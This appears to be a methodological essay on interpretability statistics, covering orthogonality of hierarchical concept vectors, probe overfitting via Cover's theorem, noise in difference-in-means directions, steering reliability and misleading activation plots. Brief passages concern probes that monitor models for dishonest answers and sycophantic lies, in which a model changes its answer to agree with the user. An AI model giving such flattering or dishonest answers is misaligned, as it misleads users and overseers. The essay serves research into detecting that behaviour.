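- blegg·lant = 1/3 and blegg·blegg = 3/9 = 1/3, so blegg·(lant − blegg) = 0
- blegg·(lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube)·(lant − nant) = 0

All three orthogonality relations hold exactly for a made-up hierarchy. Golechha and colleagues define the class vectors as sums instead of averages, which breaks the first relation, because blegg·(lant − blegg) is then 1 − 3 = −2. The relations hold with averages, which also satisfy Park and colleagues' rule for a vector's length. Subtracting the mean before whitening, as in the Gemma experiments, gives the tokens cosines of −1/5 instead of 0. The three relations still hold, because blegg·lant and blegg·blegg both fall to 1/6.

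Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But whitening gives the vocabulary equal variance in all 2,048 directions, which fixes the root-mean-square cosine between tokens at about 1/√2048, or 0.022, if their lengths are similar. This holds whether or not the vectors are trained. For six random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between blegg and lant − blegg is typically about 0.013. An invented hierarchy therefore approximately passes the orthogonality test, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that only cosines clearly smaller than order 1/√d would beat this baseline.

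But the average cosine over 33 billion pairs of tokens can be small even if related words have large cosines. Whitening does not make every pair of concepts orthogonal, so resolving the dispute requires comparisons for particular classes.

### What the control experiments rule out

Kiho Park replied on the forum LessWrong that high-dimensional geometry alone does not explain the result. Replacing a class's parent with a randomly chosen class moves the cosine far from 0.

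This control is weaker than it looks because random high-dimensional vectors also give a clearly non-zero value in this test. If the child vector c and the random parent p are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the difference c − p still contains −p, so its cosine with p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The control does show that real parents and children overlap, but that could be only because they share words.

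Another control separates these explanations by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens. This amounts to comparing a child class such as {dog, sandwich, running} with a parent class such as {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is still close to 0. Park and colleagues trace this to *set inclusion*, meaning that every word in the child class is also in the parent class. Their calculation is a larger version of the blegg example. If the parent has n words with nearly perpendicular vectors of squared length d, then p·p and p·c are both about d/n, so p·(c − p) is about 0. With all the words included, the zero is not evidence of semantic structure, and the two sides' results agree on this.

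Park and colleagues then estimated each class vector from its own random 70% of the words, so the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosine moved away from 0 to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the original vectors.

Counting shared words also gives the value of −0.2. On average, only 70% of the child's sampled words appear in the parent's sample, so p·c is 30% smaller than p·p. If the vectors are simple averages, the expected cosine is −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words and −0.19 when it has a third. With shuffled words, the parent and child vectors have nothing in common beyond this overlap. Real animal words share a component that hardly depends on which words are sampled, which keeps p·c close to p·p.

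The split test is thus good evidence that the words in a class share a component, but it is less specific about orthogonality. If the child classes make up the parent class without overlapping, the parent's average p is a weighted average of the children's averages c. The products p·(c − p) then have a weighted average of exactly 0 for any data. Only the spread of the individual children's products around 0 can show that birds and mammals have equal amounts of the animal component.

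Two other results provide more direct evidence of learned structure. Words left out when estimating their class vector scored close to the expected value on it, while random words scored near 0. After shuffling, the left-out words also scored near 0. The vectors for sibling classes such as mammal and bird had clearly positive cosines, which disappeared after shuffling.

| Result in Gemma-2B | Do random or shuffled vectors give it too? |
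|---|---|
| Categories form simplices | Yes |
| Parent is orthogonal to child − parent, all words included | Yes |
| Parent is orthogonal to child − parent, separate samples | No |
| Left-out words score high on their own class vector | No |
| Sibling classes have clearly positive cosines | No |

Park and colleagues' intervention test adds little evidence. They added a plant-to-animal vector of length 1 to the final activation, which raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by an average of −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. Because the last step is linear, these changes are inner products between the added vector and the word vectors. After whitening, an unrelated unit vector would also have an average effect near 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The 5.1 increase is inflated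 because they estimated the vector from the same words they tested. If the vector were estimated from simple averages, two random groups of 50 words would give an effect of about 9.

The method applies only to the final layer and to single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four models and included names that span several tokens. They fitted a linear map from each child's activation to its parent's, and used it to derive a vector for each parent. For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. Across the models, the vectors identified the correct parent in 74–84% of cases, compared with 0.7–1.8% when the parent labels were shuffled. This is evidence that the models learned a hierarchy that can be read linearly,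 and it doesn't rely on orthogonality.

### Hierarchical geometry from word co-occurrence

Structure that training produces may still not serve the purpose researchers attribute to it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. Its theory concerns word2vec, an earlier method that learns one fixed vector per word from such counts.

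They begin with a measure of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. In Wikipedia, its average falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the WordNet hierarchy. In the idealised theory, this measure equals the inner product of the two word vectors, so with their fitted values

inner product = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × number of steps)

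They prove that, for a regular binary tree of words, the leading principal components then split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. In their example, one component separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Complete 15-word trees matched this pattern much more closely than shuffled words did, both in word2vec and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

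The formula produces directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal. For example, a class might contain only "animal", "bird" and "fish", with "bird" and "fish" each one step from "animal" and two steps from each other. If the class vector is the average of the three word vectors, its squared length is 0.947 and its inner product with "bird" is 0.902. The cosine between the class vector and the bird-minus-class difference is −0.04. Nava and Wyart applied Park and colleagues' full procedure, including the separate 70% samples, to vectors built from the formula. The cosines were again close to 0 but not exactly 0, even though these vectors contained no noise.

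Park and colleagues' theory and Nava and Wyart's both hold that the hierarchy in Gemma is real and that training produced it, but they give different reasons. In Park and colleagues' theory, exact orthogonality follows from the requirement that the animal vector should not change the odds between kinds of animal, and any deviation is noise or imperfect learning. In Nava and Wyart's theory, approximate orthogonality is a by-product of word statistics, so some deviation would remain even with unlimited data. More precise measurements could distinguish the two, since Nava and Wyart's theory predicts the size and direction of each deviation. Their proof has not been extended to the training of transformers. Even if the geometry does arise from word statistics, it could still be useful to the model.

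### Orthogonality and independence

Researchers often treat orthogonal concepts as independent. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, writes that near-orthogonality in high dimensions "establishes representational independence as a default". *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes near-zero causal inner products between concepts as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable.

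A near-zero cosine between two concept directions is weak evidence that training actively kept the two concepts apart, because unrelated directions usually have a near-zero cosine too. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random isotropic pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031. Even if training that keeps concepts apart always produced a value in this range, observing one would raise the odds of that explanation over chance by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

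If two features' representation vectors are exactly perpendicular, reading one feature with its own vector gives the same result whether or not the other is active. The features can still be correlated in text. For example, a model could represent "is in French" and "mentions Paris" along perpendicular vectors even though the two often occur together. Elhage and colleagues' small networks also represented correlated features along perpendicular vectors when they had enough dimensions.

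Changing one feature can alter another's effect even when their directions are orthogonal. Let x₁ and x₂ be the components of an activation along two perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron's output when x₂ = 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when x₂ = 1.

More generally, suppose two small vectors u and v are added to an activation. For any smooth function of the activation, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by about uᵀHv, where H is the function's matrix of second derivatives. Orthogonality means that uᵀv = 0, which by itself doesn't constrain uᵀHv. The two are proportional for all u and v only if H is a multiple of the identity matrix, and there is no general reason for the later layers of a trained network to have that property.

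In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that directions controlling whether a model refuses a request can be orthogonal and still affect each other when researchers intervene on them. They therefore define independence by the effects of interventions instead of by angles. To test whether two concepts are independent in this sense, a researcher has to change one and measure whether the other's effect on the output changes.

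### When a cosine is informative

A cosine clearly above its chance level is much better evidence that two directions are related. For example, the positive cosines between mammal and bird vanish when the word vectors are shuffled. Similarly, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that sparse autoencoder features that tend to be active in the same texts also lie near each other, far more than random geometry would predict.

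Shared data can also raise a cosine. With shuffled word vectors, the directions for a class of 50 words and a parent class of 200 words that contains it have a cosine of about √(50/200), or 0.5. This problem affects the comparison between mammal and animal, but not the one between mammal and bird, because those two classes have no members in common.

Cosines can also be informative when they are closer to 0 than chance predicts. One pair is rarely enough to show this, since about 1 random pair in 200 has a cosine within 0.0001 of 0 in 4,096 dimensions. A set of concepts allows a much stronger test. One hundred vectors form 4,950 pairs, and if the vectors are random and isotropic, the root-mean-square cosine will be 0.0156, give or take about 1%. A value of 0.012 would be far below chance, even though no single cosine in the set would look remarkable. Guha's optimised vectors show that sets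 with unusually small cosines are possible.

Estimation error makes this kind of orthogonality hard to detect. Even if two concept vectors are exactly perpendicular, random error in the estimates will generally give them a non-zero cosine. Whitening a small set of vectors with their own covariance has the opposite effect, producing cosines far below chance from any data. The random or shuffled vectors used for comparison therefore have to go through the same estimation and whitening as the real ones.

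## Learning a direction from few examples

Researchers usually estimate a concept's direction from a few dozen to a few thousand labelled examples, in a space with thousands of dimensions. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels, including random ones. Even a probe that classifies new examples well can be at a large angle to the true direction, so good accuracy does not make its angles with other directions meaningful.

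### Why training accuracy proves nothing

A linear probe separates two classes perfectly if some flat boundary has all of one class on one side and all of the other on the opposite side. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ᴺ ways to label N points in d dimensions allow such a boundary through the origin:

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

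*Cover's theorem* requires the points to be in *general position*, meaning every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. For four points in a plane, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16.

The proof adds one point at a time. The new point falls on one side of any boundary that separates the first N points, so at least one label for that point works. Both labels work only if some separating boundary passes through the new point. Such boundaries correspond to boundaries in the (d − 1)-dimensional space perpendicular to that point, so C(N, d − 1) labellings allow both. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and the formula follows from C(1, d) = 2.

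When N is at most d, the sum equals 2ᴺ, so every labelling is separable. When N = 2d, exactly half are. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore separate any labelling of 4,096 points and half of all labellings of 8,192 points. The share of separable labellings falls from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400. Adding a threshold to the probe has the same effect as adding one dimension.

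If the activations lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace, k replaces d in the formula. A low effective dimension alone does not prevent separation, because small variations in the remaining directions are enough. A penalty on the probe's weights can discourage it from using these variations.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral categories, such as care and fairness, on the language model OLMo-2 1B. Each probe had 64 training sentences in 2,048 dimensions, so it could have fitted any of the 2⁶⁴ possible labellings of those sentences, and only its accuracy on other sentences is informative.

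### What each comparison rules out

Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it generalizes, provided those examples are independent of the training set. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed activations from chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Activations from one chain are strongly correlated, so they held out whole questions. The test set also has to be large enough. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

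A high held-out score still does not show which property the probe reads. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, then label new sentences correctly without using any grammatical information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the *control task* to measure this kind of memorisation. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, the task assigns each distinct word a random tag and labels every occurrence of the word with that tag. A probe can predict these labels on new sentences only by recognising words it saw in training. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

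Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy. Probes on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, had about the same part-of-speech accuracy as probes on a random representation, but much higher selectivity.

Control tasks have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they look unlike natural language, because a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. A probe therefore does best by memorising each word's tag and guessing the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. It found that control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the model represents word identity clearly,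 rather than that the probe is too powerful.

Researchers can adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied each activation from a chain into a run that had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether the model then answered correctly. Early activations led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One control gave every position a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.84, against 0.62 and 0.55 for the two controls, so position explains some but not most of the probes' advantage over guessing.

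Good results on held-out data and a control task don't show that training created the distinction, because a network with random weights can preserve word identities. Probing an untrained network tests whether training created it. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes averaged 51% accuracy at the start of OLMo-2's training, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 97% after 5,000 training steps.

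| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | The probe only fitted its training set | It may read a correlated property, such as length |
| Control task | The probe only recognises words or positions | It may use another shortcut |
| Untrained network | The input and architecture alone explain the score | The model may not use the property |

### The noise in a difference in means

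Suppose the activations in each class vary independently in every coordinate with standard deviation σ, and the two class means are δ apart along a unit vector u. A researcher computes the difference in means from n examples per class. Each coordinate of a class average has variance σ²/n, so each coordinate of the difference has variance 2σ²/n.

The estimate is therefore δu + e, where the noise vector e has an average squared length of 2σ²d/n. In high dimensions, e is nearly perpendicular to u, so the estimate's squared length is about δ² + 2σ²d/n, of which only δ² comes from the true difference. The squared cosine between the estimate and the truth is

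δ² / (δ² + 2σ²d/n)

Two estimates made from separate examples share only the true difference, because their noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. Their inner product is therefore about δ², the squared length of the true difference, and the cosine between them is about the square of each estimate's cosine with the true direction. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction, the cosine between the two estimates is about 0.25.

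With d = 4,096, n = 50, σ = 1 and δ = 5, the noise term is 163.8 and δ² is 25. The estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with the true direction, which is an angle of 69°. Two independent estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with each other, which is an angle of 82°.

Yet each estimate classifies about 82% of new points correctly. Projecting onto the estimate reduces the gap between the class means from 5 to 0.36 × 5 ≈ 1.82, while the standard deviation within each class remains 1. With the threshold halfway between the means, a point is misclassified if it falls more than 0.91 standard deviations from its class mean toward the other class, which happens 18% of the time. Most of the estimate's length lies along irrelevant directions, but this doesn't increase the variation in the score, because the points in each class vary equally in every direction.

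| Examples per class | Cosine with the truth | Cosine between two estimates | Accuracy on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 82% |
| 250 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 99% |

Accuracy therefore levels off long before the estimated direction stabilizes. The separation between classes on the training points is misleading. With 50 examples per class, the training classes appear 13.7 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, but shuffled labels would give about 12.8.

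If the variance differs across directions, the noise term becomes 2 tr Σ/n, where tr Σ is the total variance within a class, so the effect of a low effective dimension depends on the total variance. Suppose the activations vary with standard deviation 1 along only 50 directions, including the true one. The noise term falls from 163.8 to 2, the cosine with the true direction rises to 0.96, and the cosine between two estimates is 0.93.

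But if the same total variance of 4,096 is concentrated in 50 directions, the noise term does not change, so the average cosine between two estimates is still about 0.13. The chance level, however, rises from 0.016 to 0.14, so one such cosine no longer distinguishes a real signal from chance. Accuracy falls to about 54%, because the points now have a standard deviation of about 9 along the estimated direction. A trained probe can do much better if the true difference lies outside the noisy directions, since it can learn to ignore them.

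### Comparing estimated directions

Noise lowers the cosine between directions estimated from different datasets. It multiplies the true cosine by each estimate's cosine with its own true direction. In the case with 50 examples per class, two datasets with the same true direction would give a cosine of 0.13. Papers often treat a low cosine as a sign that the model represents the property differently in each dataset, but noise alone can produce one.

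Researchers can correct for this by measuring the reliability of each estimate. They split the concept's dataset in half, estimate the direction from each half and take the cosine r between the two. The squared cosine between the full-data estimate and the true direction is then about 2r/(1 + r). To correct the measured cosine between two concepts, they divide it by each estimate's cosine with its own true direction. If both of those cosines are 0.36, a measured value of 0.10 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.77. The division also multiplies the measurement error by the same factor, which is more than seven here.

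Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on different sets of 500 examples from one distribution. They take the low cosines between the probes as a sign that the probes are diverse. But low cosines do not show that the probes detect toxicity in different ways, because noisy estimates of a single direction also have low cosines with each other. If two independent estimates each have a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction, their cosine with each other is only about 0.25.

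Comparisons of directions across layers or methods usually reuse the same examples, so shared noise can raise the cosine between the directions. Accidental differences between two sets of texts persist in the residual stream, so the difference-in-means vectors at neighbouring layers can be nearly parallel even when the labels are shuffled. Applying the same shuffled labels at both layers gives the right chance level for the cosine.

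A similar problem affects *bootstrapping*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original examples, allowing repeats. Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 samples for each moral category and called a direction stable if its average cosine with the resampled directions was above 0.8. The averages were 0.74–0.80 in the early layers and mostly above 0.8 later. But the resampled directions share examples with the original, so even for a difference in means computed from pure noise, the expected cosine is about 1/√2, or 0.71. A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.44 between directions estimated from independent sets of examples.

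The exact values may differ for Reblitz-Richardson's trained probes, but the consequences could be large. The six moral directions had average pairwise cosines of 0.23–0.27 in the stable layers, far below the 0.95 that Reblitz-Richardson would take as a sign of collapse into a single direction. If independent estimates of one direction have a cosine of only 0.44 with each other, the six could not reach that threshold even if they had collapsed completely. The evidence that the moral categories share something is stronger, because six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013 under the same procedure.

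The choice of method also matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so even means of pure noise would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The median cosine was 0.82 for probe vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but 0.99 for differences in means. Much of the probe vectors' apparent agreement could therefore come from shared data.

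The probe vectors also pointed far from the differences in means. Mehrafarin and Konstas multiplied each probe vector by the activations' covariance, which gives the direction in which activations change as the probe's score rises. This direction's median cosine with the difference in means was 0.99, but its cosine with the probe vector was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. Some of a classifier's weights only cancel noise, so a probe vector and a difference in means can detect the same property even when the cosine between them is low.

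For predicting whether a probe will work elsewhere, its scores are more useful than its angle. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true from false statements of several kinds in Llama 3.3 70B. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimension below 100. Ordinary cosines between probe vectors explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one dataset to another. A cosine weighted by the test data's covariance Σ explained 98%:

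w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example with n = 50, it is about 0.53 for two estimates whose ordinary cosine is 0.13, because both respond to the real difference between the classes. It predicts well partly because a probe trained on the test dataset separates that dataset's classes almost perfectly, so matching its scores is nearly the same as classifying correctly.

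Transfer tests can also show differences that noise cannot explain. Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind of statement they were trained on, but probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Noise alone would have lowered both scores. However, a probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, so poor transfer does not rule out a shared direction.

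### Agreement among examples and steering

Difference-in-means vectors also serve as steering vectors, and steering works much better for some behaviours than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated whether the training examples explain why. Braun ran the experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about an AI assistant's behaviour and opinions. For each question, Braun took the layer 13 activation with the answer that matched the behaviour appended, and subtracted the activation with the other answer appended. The steering vector was the average of 250 of these differences.

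Braun then added the vector while the model answered 500 other questions, and measured how the matching answer's score changed relative to the other answer's. On average the vectors had the intended effect, but in about a third of cases the change went the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Datasets with higher *directional agreement*, the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean, had larger steering effects and fewer changes in the wrong direction. Both relationships were statistically significant. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were typically about twice as long as their mean, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable, they were typically more than four times as long because they largely cancelled out when averaged, which corresponds to an average cosine below 0.25. Even 250 random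 differences would have an average cosine of about 1/√250, or 0.06, because each one contributes to the mean. Behaviours that were hard to steer therefore typically had low agreement, but more than random differences would produce.

A shortage of examples cannot explain the failures. With a length ratio of 4 and 250 pairs, the noise formula gives a cosine of about 0.97 between the estimated mean and the true one. Braun's measurements are consistent with this. For most datasets, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and vectors from 150 pairs had one above 0.95. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, but that overlap alone would produce cosines of only 0.45 and 0.55. In the hard datasets, the mean is well estimated but represents the individual examples poorly.

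Braun acknowledges that the correlation does not prove that disagreement causes the failures. Vector length is another possible cause. Individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, so datasets whose differences agreed more had longer mean differences, which Braun used as steering vectors without rescaling them to a common length. However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the mean difference and how well steering worked. This makes length a less likely explanation, although only a test with vectors of equal length could exclude it in Braun's data.

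Braun also found that steering tends to succeed when the two classes separate well along the steering vector. Along directions chosen by trained classifiers, the classes separated completely even in datasets that were hard to steer. This separation is only weak evidence about the model, because Braun plotted the same points used to train the classifiers. There were only 1,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions, so Cover's theorem guarantees that some direction separates the classes however the points are labeled.

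Changing the format of the training prompts produced steering vectors with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, although their average effects were similar. Noise does not explain this spread. The earlier workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), reports that vectors from 200–500 samples of the same format have cosines above 0.99 with each other. With only 5–30 samples, the vectors vary so much that noise hides the differences between formats. Some formats record the activation before the model answers and others after the answer is in place, so the different directions are unsurprising.

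### How many examples are enough?

The number of examples needed depends on whether the researcher wants a detector or a direction. Detectors often need few. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on between 90 and 900 labelled examples from six models. AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 examples and from 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used about 100 examples per class to detect persuasion and notes that a few hundred have been enough in other recent work. Neither result shows that the probe vectors would stay the same with new examples, and Wehner and Fritz's vectors did not, even with 500 examples.

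Monitoring for rare misbehaviour poses a harder problem, because positive examples may be scarce while negative ones are plentiful. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the noise term for a difference in means becomes

σ²d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With five positive examples, increasing the negatives from five to 1,750 halves the noise. Further negatives barely help, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the positives.

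In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this situation on spam and dishonest answers. With 1–10 positive examples, using all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of their five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50–150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Spam is an easy concept for current models, so the method still has to be shown to work on subtler misbehaviour.

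Doubling the number of positive examples with messages written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but using 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse. Some of the generated messages were very similar to each other. Near-copies share accidental features, so averaging does not cancel those features out, and a probe can end up detecting the language model's style.

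## What two-dimensional pictures of activations can and cannot show

A two-dimensional plot of activations keeps two numbers for each point and discards thousands. Choosing those two numbers involves fitting to the data, just as training a probe does. Depending on the choice, the plot can hide real structure in the activations and show structure that isn't there.

### Random projections and searched ones

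In the earlier example, two groups of activations have means 5 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions. Projecting them onto the line through the means separates them almost perfectly. But along a random direction the gap between the means is typically 5/64, or about 0.08 standard deviations, so a plot along random directions shows a single bell-shaped cloud.

Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1984 that, under mild conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian. Each projected value is a sum of many small contributions, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) gives explicit error bounds and extends the result to projections onto several dimensions. The approximation is good when the vectors have similar lengths and no direction accounts for too much of the variance. A random projection that looks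 Gaussian is therefore no evidence that the data lack structure.

When there are fewer activations than dimensions, a researcher who searches for a projection can find one that shows almost anything. For example, a researcher can set the horizontal positions of 1,000 activations with a weighted sum of their 4,096 coordinates plus a constant. That gives 1,000 equations and 4,097 adjustable numbers, so unless the data are degenerate, the researcher can choose every point's horizontal position, and a second weighted sum does the same for the vertical positions. Even random vectors can be made to spell out a word. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) credits Pires and Branco with the general result that, for n points in at least n − 1 dimensions, some projection matches any two-dimensional arrangement, up to stretching, shearing and shifting.

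Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) proved a related result for Gaussian noise. According to *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019), they showed that if the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of points, then for any chosen distribution with mean 0, some direction gives projected values that approach it. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) points out that such a direction may be computationally hard to find even if it exists. But when dimensions outnumber points, it is easy to find by solving linear equations.

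### Smooth curves from random walks

Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the data along the directions in which they vary most. It uses no labels, so researchers can't fit the plot to a shape they chose in advance, but the method itself introduces characteristic shapes.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what it does to a random walk, in which every position is the previous one plus an independent random step. In high dimensions the steps are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of two positions depends only on how many steps they share. PCA of a table with this pattern gives cosine waves. If the walk has n steps, its position at step t along the kth component is proportional to

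cos(πkt/n)

and that component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first holds 61% and the second 15%. The effective dimension is only 2.5, even if the walk takes place in 10,000 dimensions.

Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. A long, directionless walk therefore produces a smooth U-shaped path with 76% of the variance in two dimensions. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the rest behave as before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that, during training, the weights of the image classifier ResNet-50 had a variance distribution like that of a random walk with drift.

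Shinn (2023) showed that smoothly varying data, not only random walks, can have oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. If the similarity between two moments depends only on the time between them, the components are close to sine and cosine waves. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem, because new data with the same smoothness give the same waves. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) comment that dimensionality reduction optimises specific statistical features, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

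PCA can also hide a real shape if the researcher plots the wrong components. The weekday circles in GPT-2 small usually appear in the second and third components, because the first mostly reflects how strongly the feature is active.

t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods that try to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it on the page. They do not preserve larger distances, so the gaps between clusters, and the clusters' sizes, can be misleading. Both methods can also break up a continuous cloud into apparent clusters, depending on the settings.

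### Maps, story paths and circles

Three published pictures guard against these artefacts to different degrees. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) presents maps drawn from the activations of place names. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows stories as curved paths through a space of emotions, based on experiments in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026). *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows the weekday and month circles.

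| Picture | Fit | Held-out data | Chance level | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps (Gurnee and Tegmark) | Linear probe for latitude and longitude | Test places and whole countries | Guessing, but not the spelling of the names | On single neurons, not on the map |
| Story paths (Bigelow and colleagues) | UMAP on the most extreme sentences | 500 stories | A set of arbitrary concepts, but no random paths | Steering towards each emotion |
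| Circles (Engels and colleagues) | PCA without labels, then a probe for position on the circle | Plane from a separately trained sparse autoencoder | None for the order of the points | Replacing the position on the circle |

Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe on the real coordinates of places, so it was fitted to reproduce the shape of the world. They plotted only places held out from training, which rules out a fit that only memorised its training points. In Llama 2 70B, the probe explained 91% of the variance in the positions of places worldwide, 86% in the United States and 36% in New York City.

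A model that stored only each place's country could produce a reasonable world map, because the probe could learn to put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole countries during training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left out the country. For boroughs of New York, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from guessing. The probe tended to place the left-out countries in the right direction but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the probe reads a feature the model had learned.

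Beating random guesses is weak evidence, because the spelling of a name often reveals the region. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple inputs allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, a score of 0.9 covers 80% of the available range. The paper applies a floor computed from the input text alone to four well-known probing studies, including one on geography. Some of the studies' claims hold up, but the text largely explains others. A map should therefore score above such a floor, not just above guessing, before it counts as evidence that the model adds information beyond what the names contain.

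For the story paths, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they prompted it to rate six emotions from 0 to 10, and they separately recorded its activations on the story alone. Linear probes predicted the ratings from these activations with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the activations carry information about emotion.

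The curved paths are weaker evidence. UMAP places a new point near the fitted points it most resembles, so almost any path will follow the plotted shape. Each activation also comes from a text that includes all the earlier sentences, so successive points will tend to be close together whether or not the model tracks emotions. A comparison with paths from stories with shuffled sentences would help, but the paper's main text doesn't include one.

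In one of the plotted stories, happiness drops when the hero falls into a hole and recovers after a rescue. The second principal component of a random walk has the same shape, or its mirror image. PCA fitted to a single story's activations could therefore show a fall and recovery whatever the plot. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the projection to many stories, and the drop also appears directly in the ratings.

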